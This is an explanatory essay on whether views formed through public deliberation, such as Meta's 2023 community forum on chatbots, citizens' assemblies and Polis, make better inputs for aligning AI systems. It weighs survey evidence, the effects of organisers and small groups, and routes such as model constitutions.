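# Whether public deliberation yields better inputs for aligning AI

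## How the public is asked about AI, and why it matters when

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems must decide how those systems should behave, such as which topics a chatbot may discuss and whose views it should draw on. Since 2023, several companies have asked the public such questions. This is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Some organisers only collect answers, while others first give participants time to learn about a question and discuss it, which political theorists call deliberation. People often answer differently after deliberating, so a developer who wants to follow the public's views must choose between the answers people give before and after.

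Meta faced this problem in October 2023, when it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend forum on chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. One question was how often a chatbot should tell users that they are dealing with a bot. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the answers of the 393 American participants before and after they deliberated. The changes are calculated from unrounded shares.

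| A chatbot should tell users that it is a bot | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time it responds | 33.6% | 19% | −14.5 |
| Periodically, for example every few questions | 27.2% | 37% | +9.4 |
| When they first register | 30.4% | 39% | +8.3 |
| Never, since users should assume it | 5.5% | 3% | −2.2 |
| Don't know | 3.3% | 2.3% | −1.0 |

In the United States, a developer who followed the most popular option would have written a rule for constant reminders after the first survey and for a single notice at registration after the second. No option had a majority in either survey. In the other three countries, the single notice was the most popular option in both surveys.

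The American reversal may be sampling error. With 393 respondents, a gap between two options has to reach roughly eight points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation, and the leading option was ahead by only three points before deliberation and two points after. The fall in support for constant reminders, from a third of participants to a fifth, is the solid finding. The rule a developer would write also depends on whether they look for the largest group or the middle position. With the options ordered from most to least frequent, the middle participant chose "periodically" in both surveys, so a developer who used the middle position would have written the same rule both times. A majority also wanted recurring reminders in both surveys (61% before, 56% after).

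### A deliberative poll, step by step

Meta's forum was a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Fishkin started from what social scientists call rational ignorance. One person's opinion has so little effect on policy that most people have no good reason to spend hours studying an issue. Ordinary polls therefore pick up "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines", as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* puts it. A deliberative poll gives a sample of people a reason to study the issue and the time to do it.

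1. The organisers survey a random, representative sample on the questions at issue. For Meta's forum the polling firm YouGov recruited from panels that people join by choice, and weighted the results to match each country's population, which is a looser procedure than a pure random draw.
2. They invite members of the sample to an event and give them briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee vetted the materials for Meta.
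3. Participants join small groups at random. A facilitator runs each discussion, allotting turns, prompting quiet members and moving the group through the agenda. In 2023 the facilitator was software on a video platform, which also stepped in when people became uncivil.
4. Each group formulates questions, and experts who disagree with one another answer them in a plenary session. Small groups and plenaries alternate.
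5. Participants answer the original questions again.

The groups don't draft anything and don't have to agree. The organisers collect only recordings and two sets of answers to the same questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab interprets the difference between the two sets as "the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. This is a claim about millions of people who did not take part, while the surveys show only what the participants answered on two occasions.

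### What two surveys can show

An initial view is what a participant says before any learning or discussion. A considered view is what the same person says after deliberating. Chang and colleagues stress that this includes opinions participants kept after hearing the counterarguments. Calling a view "considered" describes how someone reached it and doesn't imply that the view is good.

The table shows only the net change in the group's answers. Many more people may have changed their answers than it suggests, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. In the American group, the two options that gained support rose by a combined 17.7 points, so at least 17.7% of participants must have switched.

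Opinions also change without a forum, because news breaks or because being surveyed makes people think more about a question. Organisers therefore recruit a control group of comparable people who answer both surveys but do not deliberate. They usually estimate the forum's effect by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change, a method called difference in differences.

For bot disclosure, Chang and colleagues calculate the forum's effect from average answers, on a scale where a higher number means rarer reminders. American participants moved from 2.18 to 2.33, while the control group moved from 2.56 to 2.52. The difference in differences is 0.204, which is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the forum probably did move participants towards rarer reminders. But participants favoured more frequent reminders than the control group both before and after the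 forum, so the two groups were not quite comparable on this question. The averages match the published shares if the four options are numbered one to four and "don't know" is counted as five, which awkwardly treats having no opinion as a step beyond "never". Because the report gives only averages for the control group, it does not show whether the leading option also changed among Americans who did not take part.

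### Other ways of asking

Deliberative polls are one format among several that organisers have used for questions about AI, and most of the others measure views only once.

| Format | What participants do | When organisers record views | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey | Answer questions | Once | Initial views |
| Deliberative poll | Answer, learn, discuss, answer again | Before and after | Initial and considered views on the same questions |
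| Citizens' assembly | Learn, discuss, draft, vote | Mainly at the end, on the text they have written | Recommendations |
| Polis | Vote on short statements and add their own | As they vote on each statement | Opinion groups and points of agreement |

A Swiss project shows how a survey differs from an assembly. The organisers, at the federal technology institute in Lausanne (EPFL), wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Of the 734 people who filled in the questionnaire, 90% agreed that AI systems should always tell users clearly when they are dealing with a machine. Respondents did not have to choose between one notice at registration and a reminder after each reply, so people who favoured either could agree. The result is therefore not clear evidence of a stronger demand than the one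 Meta found, though it looks far stronger.

The EPFL team then drew 40 people by weighted lottery from the 177 respondents who were willing and free to attend for four days. The 40 heard from experts and politicians, narrowed eight clusters of issues down to five, and wrote 20 proposals, voting when they could not agree on a text. Assemblies of this kind and deliberative polls are both minipublics, which are small, roughly representative groups of citizens that organisers bring together to deliberate on behalf of a larger public, or as a model of it. In an assembly, participants write the proposals themselves, whereas the organisers of a deliberative poll fix the questions in advance. The Swiss participants came up with a label certifying that a human made a piece of work, an idea that no survey question had covered and that a deliberative poll would have missed. But because the 20 proposals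 did not exist until the participants wrote them, there is no earlier vote to compare with the final one. An exit questionnaire found that participants had come to see AI more favourably on average, but this change in general attitude does little to explain how they came to prefer one proposal over another.

Polis is an online tool for much larger numbers of people. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works. Participants see short statements one at a time, in a partly random order, and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, which moderators may screen, but they cannot reply to each other. The software arranges participants on a two-dimensional map according to how similarly they vote, and divides them into between two and five opinion groups. It then looks for statements that all groups tend to accept. For each group it estimates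 the probability of agreement as

(1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

and multiplies the estimates together. Suppose there are two groups. A statement with 90% agreement in one and 20% in the other scores 0.18, while a statement with 60% in both scores 0.36. The second statement ranks higher even if the first group is so large that the first statement has more supporters overall.

This protects minorities better than a simple count does. It is doubtful, though, that Polis amounts to deliberation. Small and colleagues call it that, and people who read a few dozen statements by strangers may well learn something from them. But nobody has to answer an objection or hear an expert, and the developers' documentation lists "forming snap judgments" among the things that humans do well. Polis votes are best treated as initial views, or close to it, and without a second round of voting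 they cannot show whether those views changed.

### How answers reach an AI system

The public's answers can shape the rules of a large AI system in several ways, but each requires someone at the company or a research group to translate the answers into rules. Members of the public do not write the rules of any such system directly.

Public input can reach a model through an AI constitution or model specification, a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or judge the model's behaviour. In Constitutional AI, the model compares possible responses against these principles, and the developer trains it towards the ones that fit. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, built a constitution from the Polis votes of about 1,000 Americans. One of its 75 principles, listed in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public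 input process*, favours the response "that most identifies that the response is coming from an AI". Because the model applies the principle to one response at a time, the wording, if anything, favours disclosure in every reply. Support for that option fell among Meta's American participants after they deliberated.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of a series of prompts. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where the rankings departed from the Spec and turned them into proposed amendments. An internal review adopted some and rejected or postponed others. Participants ranked the responses without discussing them and never saw the amendments. The OpenAI team concedes that participants judged each case in isolation from competing principles, and that better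 results would need "more time for deliberation".

Ratings can also enter training directly, without a written document. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. The legal study *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts the "opaque choices by crowdworkers" in this method with a constitution, whose principles outsiders can read and dispute. A minipublic can debate a sentence about disclosure, but it would struggle to debate the thousands of comparisons from which a model learned a tendency to disclose. Developers could let raters discuss difficult cases first, but the method ordinarily relies on quick individual judgements.

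Product policy is a looser route, because the company reads the results and decides for itself what to do about features, defaults and user controls. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, wrote that the 2023 forum could inform the company's "long-term approaches" and that its teams were reviewing the findings. In the article, Meta promises further forums in other regions but does not commit to any change in how its chatbots behave, including whether they disclose that they are bots. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a later deliberative poll, involving six companies, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants again wanted to know when they were dealing with a machine. In Stanford FSI's *People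 Shaping AI*, Joelle Pineau of Cohere, one of the six companies, welcomed the results because they underscored priorities the firm already had, a reason that can be sincere without requiring the firm to change anything.

Finally, researchers can use public views to evaluate a model that already exists. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether chatbots influence their users in an acceptable way. People disagree about which direction a chatbot should move opinion on taxes or climate policy, but they might agree that deliberation is a fair way for opinion to change. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models, three quarters of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. They compared the shifts in opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's 2023 forum.

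The conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while those about travel did not. The chatbots did worse than the polls at narrowing differences of opinion. Participants in the polls had drawn closer together, but the spread of opinion grew slightly after people talked to a chatbot, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues do not propose the benchmark as a training target, since a chatbot could produce the same shift by quite different means. This kind of evaluation depends more than any other use on the quality of deliberation. A developer writing a rule can judge people's considered views alone, but a benchmark made up of changes in opinion is sound only if those changes are good ones.

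### Three meanings of "better"

People who say that deliberation yields better input for AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

People who say deliberation improves the public's views on AI may mean that the changed views are better informed. Researchers can test this fairly directly by quizzing participants before and after. But knowing the facts is only part of answering most questions about how AI should behave. Someone who has learned how a chatbot works, and how easily users forget they are talking to one, still has to weigh the risk of deceiving users against the nuisance of constantly reminding them.

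They may mean that the views are more truly the participants' own. A view is a person's own, in this sense, if they hold it for reasons they recognise and would stand by, and did not simply follow a slanted briefing or a confident neighbour. Even accurate information doesn't guarantee this, because a skilful advocate can steer people by choosing which truths to tell. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system helped some people reflect before a group discussion. The paper treats a change of opinion as neither good nor bad in itself, because the same shift might come from weighing other perspectives or from being steered by the AI.

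Or they may mean that the views have more authority over everyone else. Suppose that all 393 Americans in Meta's forum became well informed and made up their minds freely. A chatbot user who wasn't invited, and who would still like a reminder with every reply, can fairly ask why the forum's conclusion should bind anyone outside it. Elections, by contrast, give people authority without requiring knowledge, since a vote counts in full however little the voter has read.

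Hewitt and colleagues defend their benchmark because participants gain knowledge, they change their minds for reasons they endorse, and the process is legitimate in that it does not presuppose which side is right. They admit that experts must still choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that no one can do so from a "view from nowhere". Legitimacy in this sense is also weaker than authority, since a procedure may be fair enough to serve as a benchmark for chatbots without giving its participants any right to decide for others.

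There are three main positions in the dispute over deliberation and AI. Supporters hold that learning and argument bring people closer to what they would want if they had time to think, so developers should build on these considered views. Critics of the process reply that the organisers' choices and group influence cause the change, so a differently run event would have produced different views. Others accept that the participants' views improved, but deny that a few people who have changed their minds can speak for the wider public, whose views have not changed.

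## The case for using views formed by deliberation

Supporters of deliberation suspect that many answers to ordinary surveys are not opinions at all. Fishkin and Luskin's *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005) calls most of the opinions in conventional polls "cognitively threadbare", because the typical respondent has barely thought about the question before an interviewer asks it. Fishkin later developed the argument in his book *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018). If many respondents have no settled opinion before they deliberate, a developer gains little by using their initial views, even though no organiser has influenced them.

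### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes" in 1964. He used surveys that had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a small minority seemed to hold a firm opinion, while everyone else's answers varied as if at random. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have been further from their first after four years than after two. Converse found that they were not, which suggested guessing. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not offer "no opinion" as an answer.

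Fishkin and Luskin think "minimal attitudes" is often the better term, since many respondents have a faint leaning. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that respondents have no attitude at all, and it is enough for their argument.

Psychologists have found a related problem with answers that people do think about. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher selling price on the one they had turned down. People pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the prize when naming a price. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind.

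Something similar seems to have happened in Meta's 2023 forum. Before deliberating, 50.1% of the German participants agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way they like, whether or not they are informed. Only 25.7% agreed that informed users should be free to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The first proposal permits everything the second does, provided romance with a chatbot is legal. At least 24% of the German participants therefore favoured the broader freedom but not the narrower one, presumably because only the second proposal made them think of romance.

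After deliberation, the gap in support had shrunk to 10 points. The table compares people who deliberated with people who did not, using averages published by Chang and colleagues. It shows how much higher each group scored the broader proposal than the narrower one, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Gap between the two proposals | Participants before | Participants after | Control group before | Control group after |
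|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.15 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| United States | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Spain | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Brazil | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.44 |

In Germany and the United States, the participants' two answers converged more than the control group's. In Spain and Brazil, the control group's answers converged more, without any deliberation. Discussion may help people notice that two of their answers conflict, but on this evidence, answering the questions a second time may help just as much.

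Research on constructed preferences is also a problem for supporters of deliberation. If people construct their preferences when asked, they do so at a forum too. Supporters therefore have to argue that a weekend of deliberation is a better setting for forming preferences than a few seconds on a questionnaire. They cannot claim that it uncovers preferences people already had.

### Would people reach the same view anyway?

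The standard for "better" in this literature is hypothetical. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe "full-consideration" attitudes as those people would hold if they had unlimited information and gave it unlimited reflection. No forum achieves that, but supporters believe deliberation brings people closer to it.

Some political scientists, among them Arthur Lupia, think most people's views are already close to those they would reach by studying an issue. A voter who knows nothing about a bill can still reach such a view by following a party or organisation they trust. *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia* points out that, if this is right, deliberation should change people's views little.

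People's opinions often change a good deal when they deliberate. In a 1999 deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, support for the proposal rose by 16 points, and the share of participants who knew how the prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%. A deliberative poll before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro found no appreciable change in opinion. Fishkin and Luskin suggest that six earlier referendums on Europe had already informed the Danes. This explanation fits their argument, but a single exception explained after the fact is weak support for it.

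These results are evidence against the idea that people's first answers already match the ones they would give after learning more. They do not show that the later answers are closer to full-consideration attitudes, because nobody can observe those attitudes. The shortcut argument is probably weakest on the design of AI systems, where few parties or familiar organisations have taken positions that a respondent could follow.

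### Why AI should be a clear case

Meta gave much the same reason for holding its forum. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) says that for most people it is "impossible to know what to think" about the technology. Two years later, in Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, the organisers of the forum on AI agents pointed to a "significant gap" between the technology companies are developing and the public's understanding of it. Some questions concern products that hardly anyone has used. For example, a November 2025 forum on AI wearables covered AI glasses and what people might want from wearables in ten years (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

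Demand for regulation has grown, but surveys reveal little about which rules people want. Polls give only a broad indication of how the public may judge particular proposals (Frazier 2026, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*).

However, the premise that people have barely used AI is out of date for chatbots. About 60% of participants in Meta's 2023 forum had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Fathom (2025), an organisation that surveys Americans about AI, found that nearly seven in ten had done so and nearly half used AI daily or weekly. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that large majorities of participants in Meta's October 2024 forum on agents had also used AI beforehand. That forum involved about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

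People can use chatbots without understanding how they work. In 2023, only 29.5% of the American participants could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work, and 34% knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces false or nonsensical output. Those figures rose to 37.3% and 49.6% after deliberation, so about half the group still did not know what a hallucination was when they gave their considered views. Stanford CDDRL found that participants in the 2024 forum, too, still struggled with the technical side.

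People who talk to a chatbot every day have a sound basis for judging its tone or how irritating its reminders are, but much less basis for judging whether an agent should complete a purchase without asking or what a company should do with stored conversations. The argument from non-attitudes therefore applies more strongly to agents and to features that users cannot see than to everyday experience of chatbots.

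### Fewer "do not know" answers

If many people start without an opinion, deliberation should help them form one. This appears to have happened in Meta's 2023 forum. Chang and colleagues report the share of "do not know" answers to 26 questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, in each of the four countries. The share fell in 95 of the 104 cases, stayed level in two and rose in seven, five of them in Brazil.

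Participants were most often undecided on questions about chatbots meant to entertain. One proposal was that a chatbot with an entertaining personality should not be able to answer questions outside that role. The share answering "do not know" fell from 23.5% to 12.9% among Americans and from 19.6% to 9.6% among Germans. Another proposal was that chatbots meant for amusement should prioritize unpredictable and edgy responses over predictable and inoffensive ones. On that question, the share of Germans answering "do not know" fell from 19.2% to 5.3%. The next table shows the net change in each type of answer, in percentage points.

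| Proposal | Do not know | Against | In the middle | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertaining chatbots stay in role (United States) | −10.6 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +15.6 |
| Entertaining chatbots stay in role (Germany) | −10.0 | +7.0 | −4.7 | +7.7 |
| Amusement chatbots favour edgy responses (Germany) | −13.9 | +1.1 | +7.5 | +5.4 |

On the first proposal, the Americans moved towards support while the Germans divided almost evenly. The average German rating hardly changed (5.66 before, 5.62 after), although far more people had a position after deliberating. The average alone doesn't show that effect. On edgy responses, the answer "in the middle" increased the most. Some of those participants may have weighed both sides and found them equal, and others may have had no opinion and chosen the midpoint because it seemed more respectable than saying so.

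The fall in "do not know" answers is weaker evidence for the supporters' case than it looks. As with bot disclosure, only averages are available for the control group, so "do not know" may have fallen there too, simply because people had seen the questions before. By non-attitudes, Converse meant opinions given by people who don't have one, and someone who answers "do not know" isn't giving an opinion. After two days of discussing chatbots, a participant with no opinion may feel awkward admitting it and tick a box instead. More people took a position after the forum, as supporters would expect, but the figures do not measure how much thought lay behind the new answers.

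### Agreeing on the procedure

A different argument for considered views, the one behind the chatbot benchmark of Hewitt and colleagues, does not depend on how empty the initial ones were. People who disagree about how cautious chatbots should be may still agree on a fair way of forming an answer. Fishkin and Luskin define deliberation entirely by such procedural standards, as the weighing of competing considerations through discussion that is:

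- informed, with reasonably accurate factual claims behind the arguments;
- balanced, so that arguments meet contrary arguments;
- conscientious, with participants willing to talk and listen civilly;
- substantive, so that people judge an argument on its merits and not by who makes it;
- comprehensive, covering every point of view that a significant part of the population holds.

Nothing in the list requires participants to accept a particular premise or reach a particular conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues argue that talking to people who disagree is not clearly the practice of any one political group in a liberal democracy. A conservative and a progressive could both endorse the procedure before knowing which of them would gain, and it stays legitimate even if one side moves further than the other.

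This is attractive to a company because it can defend a rule by pointing to how people arrived at it, without claiming to know what is right. But a fair procedure can produce a poor answer, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot might sometimes influence people for the better while moving them in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a less technical account by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, states two assumptions behind the benchmark. The first is that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences such as information, reflection and discussion. The second is that a different random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way.

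Both are claims about what happens at real events. If either is false, people who agree that balanced discussion is legitimate in principle may still have good reason to reject a particular forum's result.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious recent proposal would use deliberation to help slow AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and the leading AI companies. The essay appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower improvement of AI models and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed.

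Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among executives will not stop the race, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and be certain of catching a hare, which is a smaller meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after the hare only out of fear that someone else will.

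Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare is worth 4, and a hunter who waits in vain gets nothing. Waiting is the better choice if the chance that all the others stay is above 40%. With five other hunters who each stay with a probability of 80%, the chance that all five stay is only 33% (0.8⁵), so a sensible hunter leaves. If each stays with a probability of 90%, the chance is 59%, so a sensible hunter waits. A modest increase in trust changes the outcome without anyone forcing the hunters to cooperate.

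The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. On this account, the competitors need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Independent evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could provide some of the verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' reports would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly is meant to have the independence that the evaluators lack.

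This argument depends largely on whether the stag hunt is the right comparison. A government that prefers a decisive lead to a shared slowdown will race even if it trusts everyone else to hold back, and no witness will change that. The assembly would also have to be credible in both Beijing and Washington. Hewitt and colleagues concede that deliberative polling has its roots in Western liberal democracy, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share its idea of desirable influence. The procedural argument is therefore least secure in China, where this proposal most needs it.

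### Could many more people deliberate?

Most people could never attend such an assembly. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) notes that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members and that even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. It argues that AI could extend deliberation to far more people by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and moderating discussions. AI should not reach conclusions for the participants. It may, for example, find points of agreement among statements participants have written, but writing the consensus for them risks replacing their judgement.

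Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model suggested politer wording to people arguing about politics. The suggestions improved the conversations without shifting anyone's policy views in a particular direction. They also report that summaries by language models systematically underrepresent minority opinions, which is a serious flaw if a developer reads only the summary. They judge that the components can work in carefully designed settings, which does not show that they work reliably in ordinary use.

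*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf, because human attention limits participation. This would remove that limit, but it fits badly with Fishkin's reasoning. An agent that represents someone who has never thought about a question has only a non-attitude to work from. Even if the agents reach a well-argued conclusion, the user still hasn't considered the question.

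### Does being better informed make a view more one's own?

Fishkin and Luskin write that many participants come to realise that their initial positions "were not where they really wanted to be". The surveys they cite show that people changed their answers and learned facts. The claim that people now held the views they really wanted is an interpretation. Someone talked round by a skilful speaker might describe the experience in the same words.

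Some evidence suggests that deliberation helps people work out which policies serve the things they care about. Researchers could generally predict people's policy positions from their values and their beliefs about the facts better after deliberation than before. They measured this with adjusted R², the share of the variation in answers that a statistical model accounts for, corrected for the number of predictors. But the briefing materials could also have produced this result by teaching people which policies are supposed to go with which values, so the finding doesn't settle the question.

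The Danish poll addresses the worry about slanted information more specifically. Researchers also surveyed participants on arrival and found that, in the weeks before the event, supporters of the euro had mostly learned facts in its favour, and opponents had learned facts against it. During the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had been avoiding. People's everyday sources are selective too, so views formed without an organiser are also subject to outside influence. This evidence comes from a single poll, and it covers which facts people learned, not whether their final opinions were more their own.

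Stanford's researchers also reply that people can consider an issue carefully and keep their original view. Chang and colleagues report that some participants became more confident in their original opinions after reasoning them through. A forum can therefore succeed without changing anyone's mind, which answers critics who suspect that deliberation is only a method of persuasion. But it also means that nobody can tell that a forum went wrong just from whether opinions changed. The supporters' case then depends on the quality of the procedure, which people need some way to check without relying on the results.

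### Facts, trade-offs and basic values

Learning helps most when people disagree about facts or about how to balance aims they share. Companies tend to choose such questions. Meta describes the topics of the 2025 forum on agents as "difficult tradeoffs with no simple answers". Stanford FSI reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. A yes-or-no survey question about financial agents would have shown that people were wary, but not that requiring the user's approval made them less so.

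Romance with chatbots is closer to a question of basic value. Among the Germans in Meta's 2023 forum, support for letting informed users have such relationships rose from 25.7% to 37.2%, while opposition barely changed, from 50.2% to 50.5%. "Do not know" answers fell by 8.7 points and "in the middle" answers by 3.2, which together roughly equal the rise in support. Individuals may have switched in both directions, but the net shift was from undecided to support. Deliberation helped people form a view here, but there is little sign that it brought those who already disagreed any closer.

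Supporters think discussion can change people's values. Fishkin and Luskin argue that ordinary citizens are freer than legislators to rethink fundamental questions because they have no party or constituents to satisfy. People can also learn in discussion how a principle would burden someone else, and decide that they hold it less firmly than they thought. Hewitt and colleagues are more cautious. They claim that deliberation reduces political polarization on complex policy matters, but they don't extend that claim to symbolic issues tied to identity.

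The case for using views formed by deliberation is strongest on questions where participants can discover that their first answer would defeat their own purpose, such as when an AI agent should ask for approval. It is weaker where people understand the options and want different things. A German who rejects chatbot romance on principle and another who defends it on principle may both leave a forum better informed, but the developer still has to choose between their views.

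## The case that organisers and groups produce the change

Few people have settled views on AI. Supporters see this as a reason for deliberation, but sceptics think it makes the results unreliable. Someone who has never considered whether an AI agent should complete a purchase without asking has few arguments with which to counter those they hear at a forum. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) concludes from psychological experiments that discussion is least likely to shift views people have thought about a great deal. If so, organisers and fellow participants can shift people's views on AI unusually far.

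This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Every forum depends on choices that honest organisers could make differently, and each may affect what participants end up thinking.

### What a control group cannot show

Researchers can use a control group to estimate how far a forum changed people's views, but not whether it informed people or steered them, because the measured effect includes everything that happened at the event. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem. If everyone reads the same slanted briefing, comparing participants with each other won't reveal the slant. Researchers have to vary the choice they are worried about, such as the briefing, or look for differences between the small groups.

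| What could steer the result | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Questions and options | People who receive a different list of options, at random, end up favouring a different policy |
| Briefing materials | Two briefings that reviewers accept as balanced lead to different final views |
| Experts | Participants who hear different panels move in the direction each panel argued |
| Facilitation | Groups drift towards whoever talks most, or end up apart when they have different facilitators |
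| Make-up of the small groups | Groups that happen to lean one way at the start move further that way |
| A wish to please the organisers | Opinions shift mainly where the organisers' preference is obvious, and shift back when an unconnected body asks again |

Such tests need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two briefings, researchers need about 390 people per briefing, and more once they account for how members of a small group influence one another. Meta's 2023 forum had 393 American participants and would have needed twice as many to test a single choice.

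### Decisions made before anyone speaks

Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford researchers set the topics for the 2023 forum together, according to Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the event. Participants considered 38 proposals under twelve questions, all about how chatbots should behave or what users may do with them. The questions did not cover whether a company should release a humanlike chatbot or who should pay when one causes harm. Canning Malkin, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments put "a ceiling" on deliberation before anyone has selected the experts or participants. A company also limits deliberation in this way when it picks the topics.

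The options matter as well as the topics. On stored conversations, participants rated three proposals: a chatbot could use past conversations without informing the user, use them if the user was informed, or use them if the user was informed and could delete the history. The first proposal makes the other two look moderate. But participants rated each proposal separately, so they could reject all three, and they could also support another proposal for standardized responses that do not rely on user data. The agenda did not, however, let them reject the chatbot itself.

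Before the event, participants received a 50-page information pack. Even an accurate and balanced pack can move opinion in a predictable direction. If 80% of the public opposes a practice and the pack gives each side equal space, most readers will find more unfamiliar arguments on the side they reject, so the majority will probably shrink. Sunstein thinks this happened in Fishkin's deliberative poll on crime in Britain, where the share who thought stiffer sentences were effective fell from 78% to 65%. Balance can't be the whole explanation, because the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was effective fell from 57% to 38%. Balance alone might have brought that figure down to about 50%, but not well below it.

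Giving each view equal space is itself a choice by the organisers. They could instead allot space by public support, which would favour the existing majority, or by the strength of the evidence, which would require them to judge the question before the participants do. They also have to decide which views to include. Sunstein replies that people often know which views are reasonable without knowing which one is right. That works for his example, in which a discussion of affirmative action can leave out the view that slavery was good. It works less well for companion chatbots, because some people think companies should not sell them, and an organiser who leaves that view out has taken a side.

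The standard safeguard is outside review. Chang and colleagues report that the advisory committee that vetted Meta's materials in 2023 also provided many of the experts. Stanford FSI records that some of the reviewers for the 2025 forum on AI agents also sat on its expert panels. One reviewing body, the Collective Intelligence Project, is a non-profit that promotes public input into AI. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes it as a co-convener of the forum, alongside Stanford and the six companies.

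Reviewers like these can still catch errors and one-sided wording. But a reviewer who helped convene the event is not fully an outsider, and if the same people check the pack and answer questions about it, an omission is more likely to go unnoticed in the plenary session. Experts who disagree with one another are a better safeguard, because each has a reason to correct the others. In 2023, the small groups also proposed and voted on questions for a panel of six experts, so participants could ask about things the pack had left out. This safeguard fails only if all six experts share an assumption that part of the public rejects.

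### Whose arguments count as reasonable

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders admits that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", but objects that it rewards a particular way of speaking. Participants are supposed to persuade one another with calm, general reasons, and people with more education and social standing have had more practice at this. Listeners also tend to take them more seriously than others who make the same point. Sanders drew partly on research on American juries, in which men talked more than women. Some people can therefore have much more influence than others even when everyone has the right to speak.

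Sanders and the philosopher Iris Young both think that allowing only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, over those who rely on emotional speech or rhetoric (Scudder 2015). Sanders proposed testimony instead, in which people describe their own experience and perspective without first having to look for common ground. In a discussion of chatbot romance, for example, a widower might describe what it is like to talk to a chatbot every evening. A group that expects general principles could dismiss this as an anecdote, although it may be the most relevant thing anyone says.

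Meta's forum limited each contribution to 45 seconds to keep anyone from dominating. The limit doesn't control how much weight others give to what someone says, and it probably helps people who can make a point quickly. Democracy Technologies observed long silences because many participants did not realise they could give up the rest of their turn. Others kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts from the software. Their final answers counted as much as anyone else's, but the group never heard their reasons.

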